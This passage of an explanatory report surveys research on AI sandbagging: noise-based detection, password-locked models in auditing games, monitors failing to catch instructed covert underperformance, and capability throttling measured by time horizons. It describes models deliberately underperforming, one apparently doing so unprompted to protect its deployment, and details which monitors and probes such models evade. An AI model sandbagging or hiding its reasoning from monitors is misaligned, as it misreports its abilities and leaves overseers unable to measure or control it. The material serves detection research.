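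where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score with it. Honest models can score slightly above 1 by luck, because $m$ is the best of many runs.

| Model and test | $\phi$, honest | $\phi$, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Password-locked DeepSeek 7B, school mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

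The ratio exaggerates the effect when a model starts from a very low score, since going from 5% to 50% gives a ratio of 10. Still, a simple classifier using only $\phi$ distinguished honest models from sandbagging ones 96% of the time.

Mistral Large was not told to underperform, but while looking through files for the test, it found a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. It got 66.6% of 30 problems right, and in some of its reasoning it wrote that a correct answer might put its deployment at risk. Two versions of the model with added noise got all 30 right and never mentioned the note. Tice and colleagues caution that this is their only case without explicit instructions or special training, and that noise may work less well on harder tasks, which depend on more fragile abilities.

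### The auditing games

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested detection under harder conditions in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. It gave several of the models odd behaviours to cause false alarms. A blue team had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could train them. The table gives the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

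| Model | What it really was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest and small, padded with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

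The blue team judged one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. At first it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Cedar had learned to reproduce the probabilities of a much smaller model, so its mistakes looked natural. Reading its answers revealed nothing suspicious, and special prompts raised its score less than they raised the scores of some honest models.

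Probes trained to recognise deception inside the network responded to Cedar, but they also responded to double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either. After the game, the researchers tried noise, which gave an average ratio of 1.09 when a model was sandbagging and 1.04 when it wasn't. They had previously seen ratios of about 2 with models that had only been told to underperform.

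Fine-tuning on a single correct answer worked best. It restored both sandbagging models' full performance on the task they were trained on, although the blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges. Training Cedar on one task also improved it on others, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking. The method was less reliable for detecting sandbagging, because it also raised some honest models' scores by 10 points or more. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train away possible sandbagging before they measure a model, whether or not they can detect it. They add that a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that underperforms for its own reasons.

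These results are discouraging for a developer who has genuinely weakened a model. The blue team suspected Yew of hiding capabilities because they expected a model of its size to perform better. The rules also barred the red team from using models that weren't hiding capabilities but had lost more than five percentage points of performance during fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues explain that they couldn't reliably verify that such a loss was genuine.

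### GPT-6 Astra told to hold back

By 2026, frontier models had become much better at hiding deliberate mistakes. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and the accuracy of both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor read their reasoning on the questions they got wrong only after this instruction. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's.

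The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which covers answers and actions as well as reasoning, caught almost no sandbagging on WMDP from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

Astra did this because it was instructed to, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether it would do so by itself. When OpenAI only mentioned that a monitor was reading the reasoning, Astra did not hide its sandbagging any better than without the warning. Choosing a wrong answer also takes very little thought. When OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve hard mathematics problems during other work, a monitor that saw everything always noticed. A monitor may therefore still catch a model that has to reason at length about how to underperform convincingly.

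### Turning a model down to a given level

The closest thing to a general scale of capability is the time horizon, a measure developed by the non-profit METR. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the three steps in calculating it. Researchers record how long human experts need for a range of tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the length of the task, and find the length at which that chance is 50%. A suitable curve is

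$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the time an expert needs, $h$ is the time horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success declines. With $k = 0.9$, the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is only about a fifth of $h$.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Reducing a model's horizon from 27 hours to one hour would return it to about the level of the best models in March 2025, at least on such tasks. But on the curve above, the weakened model would still complete 27-hour tasks about 5% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who ran it 20 times on one of these tasks would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

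Competition makes such a large reduction unlikely. The UK institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind at hacking. If the lag is similar on other software tasks, their time horizons are roughly a quarter to half as long as those of the leading models. A model with a 27-hour time horizon, reduced to below about 7 hours, would then be weaker than one anybody can download.

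A developer would have to choose a token cap or a level of pruning, run the whole set of tasks and adjust, because no throttling method can be set directly in hours. METR (2026) stresses that the result depends on which tasks are in the set, and notes that few of its tasks remained too hard for the newest models. A throttled model should be easier to place on the scale than a leading one, because more of the tasks would be close to its limit.

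A time horizon measures only one part of a model's abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Astra's biology results were uneven too, well above the expert threshold on virology experiments but below it on laboratory protocols.

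The way a model is run also changes its capability profile. OpenAI reports that in the UK institute's tests, Astra had a horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics without written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the difference is real, switching off both models' reasoning would leave Astra with more than eight times Sol's horizon.

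A developer therefore needs a separate limit $D_i$ for each dangerous ability $i$, and the model is weak enough only if $c_i < D_i$ for every $i$. Uniform throttling has to continue until the last of these abilities falls below its limit, even if the model has become useless for most work by then. Selective throttling avoids that, but the developer has to know in advance which abilities to measure, because a one-hour horizon on software tasks, for example, doesn't show whether the model can still help someone grow a virus.
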